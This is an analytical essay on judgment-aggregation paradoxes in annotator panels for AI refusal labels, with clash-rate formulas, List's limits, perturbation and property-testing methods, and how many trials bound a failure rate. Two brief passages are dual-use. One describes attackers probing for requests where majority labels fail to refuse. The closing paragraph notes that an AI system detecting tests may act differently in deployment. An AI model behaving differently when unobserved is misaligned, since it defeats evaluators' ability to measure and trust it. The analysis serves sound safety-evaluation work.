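A low clash rate means little unless we also know how far the rule is from the exact solutions. Suppose a rule answers yes to "harmful?" at 10% of profiles, yes to "intended?" at 10%, and never refuses. If the annotators' views on the two questions are independent, the rule answers yes to both, and so clashes, at only 1% of profiles. But changing every yes to no on one question, which affects 10% of profiles, turns it into one of the exact solutions.

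Searching small cases can also miss rules that work only in large groups. The committee rule with two special members, described earlier, relies on the share of yes votes staying close to its expected value, so a search among rules for three or four voters would not find it.

### The clash rate as the panel grows

Assume that each annotator answers yes to "harmful?" and yes to "intended?" independently, each with probability p. The annotator then votes to refuse with probability p². Let M(q) be the probability that a majority of an odd number of annotators says yes when each says yes with probability q.

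The majority answers yes to both of the first two questions with probability M(p)². It votes to refuse with probability M(p²), and whenever it does, it has also answered yes to the other two questions. Subtracting gives the probability that it answers yes to the first two but doesn't refuse:

P(clash) = M(p)² − M(p²).

For three annotators, M(q) = 3q² − 2q³, and the formula simplifies to 6p⁴(1 − p)². With fair-coin views (p = 1/2), this equals 3/32, or 9.4%. Its maximum is 13.2%, at p = 2/3.

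As the panel grows, M(q) tends to 1 if q is above 1/2 and to 0 if q is below 1/2. The limit of the clash rate therefore depends on where p and p² lie:

- If p is below 1/2, both terms tend to 0, and so does the clash rate.
- If p is between 1/2 and √(1/2), or about 0.707, the first term tends to 1 and the second to 0, so the clash rate tends to 1.
- If p is above 0.707, both terms tend to 1, so the clash rate tends to 0.

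At exactly p = 1/2, M(p) stays at 1/2 and the clash rate tends to 1/4. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2001) proves the limits on either side of each threshold for a court deciding whether a defendant is liable.

| p | 3 annotators | 11 annotators | 101 annotators | 1,001 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.5% | 5.7% | 0.04% | Almost 0% |
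| 0.5 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.6 | 12.4% | 40.2% | 95.7% | Almost 100% |
| 0.7 | 13.0% | 37.7% | 58.0% | 73.7% |
| 0.75 | 11.9% | 26.8% | 10.3% | 0.003% |
| 0.9 | 3.9% | 0.8% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

The inconsistency rate for a panel of realistic size can be far from its limit, and the trend over small panels can suggest the wrong limit. In one of List's examples, each judge accepts the conclusion with probability 51% and each premise with probability 71%. The inconsistency rate rises from 12% with three judges to 44% with 31, then falls to 26% with 1,001 and approaches zero as the panel grows further.

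### One request or many

For a fixed p outside the band from 0.5 to 0.707, clashes disappear because the verdicts become nearly constant. A large panel almost always gives three noes if p is below 0.5 and three yeses if it is above 0.707. Both constant rules are on the list of exact solutions, as the theorem about a-and-b requires of any rule that seldom clashes, so this is not a genuine escape for a single value of p.

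In practice, p varies from request to request. A large panel then refuses some requests and allows others, so majority voting is no longer close to a constant rule. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that annotators answer independently. When p varies, one annotator's answer is evidence about how the others will answer the same request.

For a large panel, the clash rate over many requests is the share of requests whose p falls inside the band. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that share is 20.7%. Three annotators would clash on only 5.7% of the same requests, so adding annotators makes the problem worse. But if 0.5% of requests fall inside the band, a large panel meets the 1% target and its answers still follow the annotators' opinions, so the relaxation escapes the impossibility for that population of requests.

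The calculation also assumes that an annotator's views on harm and intent are independent. List's general condition doesn't require this. Under that condition, a large panel almost always clashes if more than half of annotators would say yes to harm and more than half would say yes to intent, but fewer than half would say yes to both. Suppose 60% would say yes to each. If their views are independent, only 36% would say yes to both and refuse, so the panel clashes. If the same people tend to see both harm and intent, 55% might refuse, and the panel doesn't clash.

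The company could measure all this directly by showing a random sample of requests to a panel of about a hundred people and counting the clashes. Three annotators per request are too few to show which requests fall inside the band.

### Perturbing the votes

Suppose 101 annotators judge a request, and each independently answers yes to "harmful?" and to "intended?" with probability p = 0.6. In a typical result, 36 say yes to both and to "refuse?", 25 see only harm, 25 see only intent and 15 see neither. Majorities of 61 then find the request harmful and intended, but only 36 annotators vote to refuse it. At least 11 annotators must change their answers to remove this clash, so it also occurs for all nearby sets of answers. If each annotator independently changes with probability 2%, the clash disappears less than once in 100,000 times.

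A panel of three clashes only if one annotator says yes to everything, one sees only harm and one sees only intent, and any change by any one of them removes the clash. Because panel size can change the impression a test gives, the researcher should perturb inputs at the scale on which the rule will operate.

Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, let an adversary choose each person's distribution of opinions from a permitted set. They prove that, under mild conditions, the highest clash rate the adversary can achieve with n people is zero, exponentially small in n, of order 1/√n, or at least some positive constant. The theorem covers any number of premises, any logical connection between the premises and the conclusion, and any quotas.

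The rate of order 1/√n arises only if the conclusion is equivalent to one premise or its negation and the quotas match. For example, if the policy is to refuse a request exactly when it is harmful, and ties are broken differently on the two questions, the answers conflict only when the vote is tied.

Because the content policy doesn't have this form, its worst clash rate with more than one annotator is either exponentially small or at least a constant. It is exponentially small if no average opinion the adversary can create leads to a clash, however ties are broken. If the permitted set includes fair-coin views, the adversary can keep the rate at about a quarter.

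### Searching for failures and weighing their cost

If the company trains its model on the majority's answers to "refuse?", the model may learn to answer requests inside the band, even though one majority considers them harmful and another considers the harm intended. People who want such answers will look for these requests. If 2% of requests are inside the band, someone who tries 100 unrelated requests has an 87% chance of finding at least one. A search that learns from each attempt may need far fewer. When inputs have many independent parts, concentration of measure implies that almost every input is close to a failure, even if failures are rare.

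At a clash, the company can also choose between following the majority's answer to "refuse?" and using the premise-based procedure, which refuses whenever majorities answer yes to the other two questions. The two procedures differ only at a clash, where the premise-based one refuses and the other doesn't. As List explains, drawing on work by Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz, the premise-based procedure is therefore at least as likely to be right when both premises are true, and following the majority's answer to "refuse?" is at least as likely to be right when at least one premise is false.

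Suppose there are three annotators, and each answers each of the first two questions correctly 60% of the time:

| Request | Premise-based procedure refuses | Majority votes to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and intended | 42.0% | 29.5% |
| Harmful but not intended | 22.8% | 14.5% |

The clash rate alone isn't enough to determine which procedure is better. The premise-based procedure refuses 12.4 percentage points more of the requests it should refuse, but it also wrongly refuses 8.3 points more of the others. If both kinds of request are equally common, it is the better choice when a missed refusal is more than two thirds as bad as a mistaken one.

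### Property testing

Property testing is a general method in computer science for checking a rule on random inputs. A property tester examines an object, such as a program, at a small number of places. It must accept any object that has the property and reject, with high probability, any object that is ε-far from having it. It may accept or reject objects in between.

Mossel points out that the quantitative Arrow theorem lets one test whether a rule that satisfies IIA ever produces cycles by drawing random profiles and looking for a cycle. Arrow's original theorem doesn't justify this test, because it guarantees only one profile that produces a cycle, which a random sample would almost certainly miss.

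The theorem about a-and-b settled a similar question. Michal Parnas, Dana Ron and Alex Samorodnitsky wanted to test whether a function copies a single input bit. They considered a test that checks whether the function returns 1 half the time and whether f(x-and-y) equals f(x)-and-f(y) for random x and y. They couldn't prove that it worked, so they used a less natural test. Filmus and colleagues showed that the original test works too. A function that nearly always passes must be close to an oligarchy or a constant, and of these only an oligarchy of one, which copies a single bit, returns 1 half the time.

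For a robust impossibility, a long enough run of trials without a failure is therefore evidence that the rule is nearly degenerate, not that it escapes the impossibility.

### How many trials are enough

A rule that fails each independent trial with probability r passes N trials in a row with probability (1 − r)^N, or about e^(−rN). This is 5% when rN is about 3. So about 3/r trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below r, because a rule with a rate of r or more would pass them all at most 5% of the time.

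*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same formula to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. After 300 operations without the complication, a surgeon can rule out a rate above 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%.

The content policy's target of 1% thus requires about 300 requests without a clash. A target of one in a thousand requires 3,000, and one in a million requires three million. If one clash occurs, the test can continue, but the required number of requests rises from about 3/r to 4.7/r, where r is the target rate.

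To show that a rule is close to an exact solution, the researcher also needs a theorem that connects the violation rate to the distance. The following trial numbers would establish, at 95% confidence, that a rule is within 1% of an exact solution:

| Test | Minimum violation rate at distance 1% | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity test | 1% | 300 |
| Cycles under a neutral rule, three options | About 0.44% | About 675 |
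| Cycles under any rule satisfying IIA, three options, 100 voters | 3 × 10^(−17) | About 10^17 |

For the neutral rule, the distance is measured on each pair separately. The last row uses Mossel's explicit bound, and its test would take more than 3,000 years at a million profiles a second. The constant in Keller's bound is too small to help.

The formula assumes independent trials. Three thousand requests generated from 30 templates may provide little more evidence than 30 requests. The formula also assumes that the researcher chose the rule before seeing the results. Suppose a researcher tests 16.8 million rules on 300 independent inputs each, and every rule fails 5% of the time. On average, three or four rules will pass with no failures. The researcher should use fresh inputs to retest any rule found by such a search.

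### Limits of the procedure

The results apply only to inputs like those in the test. If the mix of requests changes, the violation rate may change, and if people send kinds of requests that the test could never have produced, the test gives no bound on that rate. A company can't sample future requests, but it can reduce this problem by sampling from real use and repeating the test as use changes.

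Some failures are also too rare to find by sampling. A company that can run only 100,000 trials can't show that the failure rate is below about 0.003%. That rate would still allow about 300 failures in ten million uses. If a single failure would be a disaster, the company needs either a proof about how the system works or a safeguard that doesn't depend on the failure being rare.

Finally, the procedure assumes that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use. A voting rule does, because it is a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same profile. An AI system that can detect testing may behave differently at other times, and more trials of the same kind would only measure its behaviour under test more precisely.
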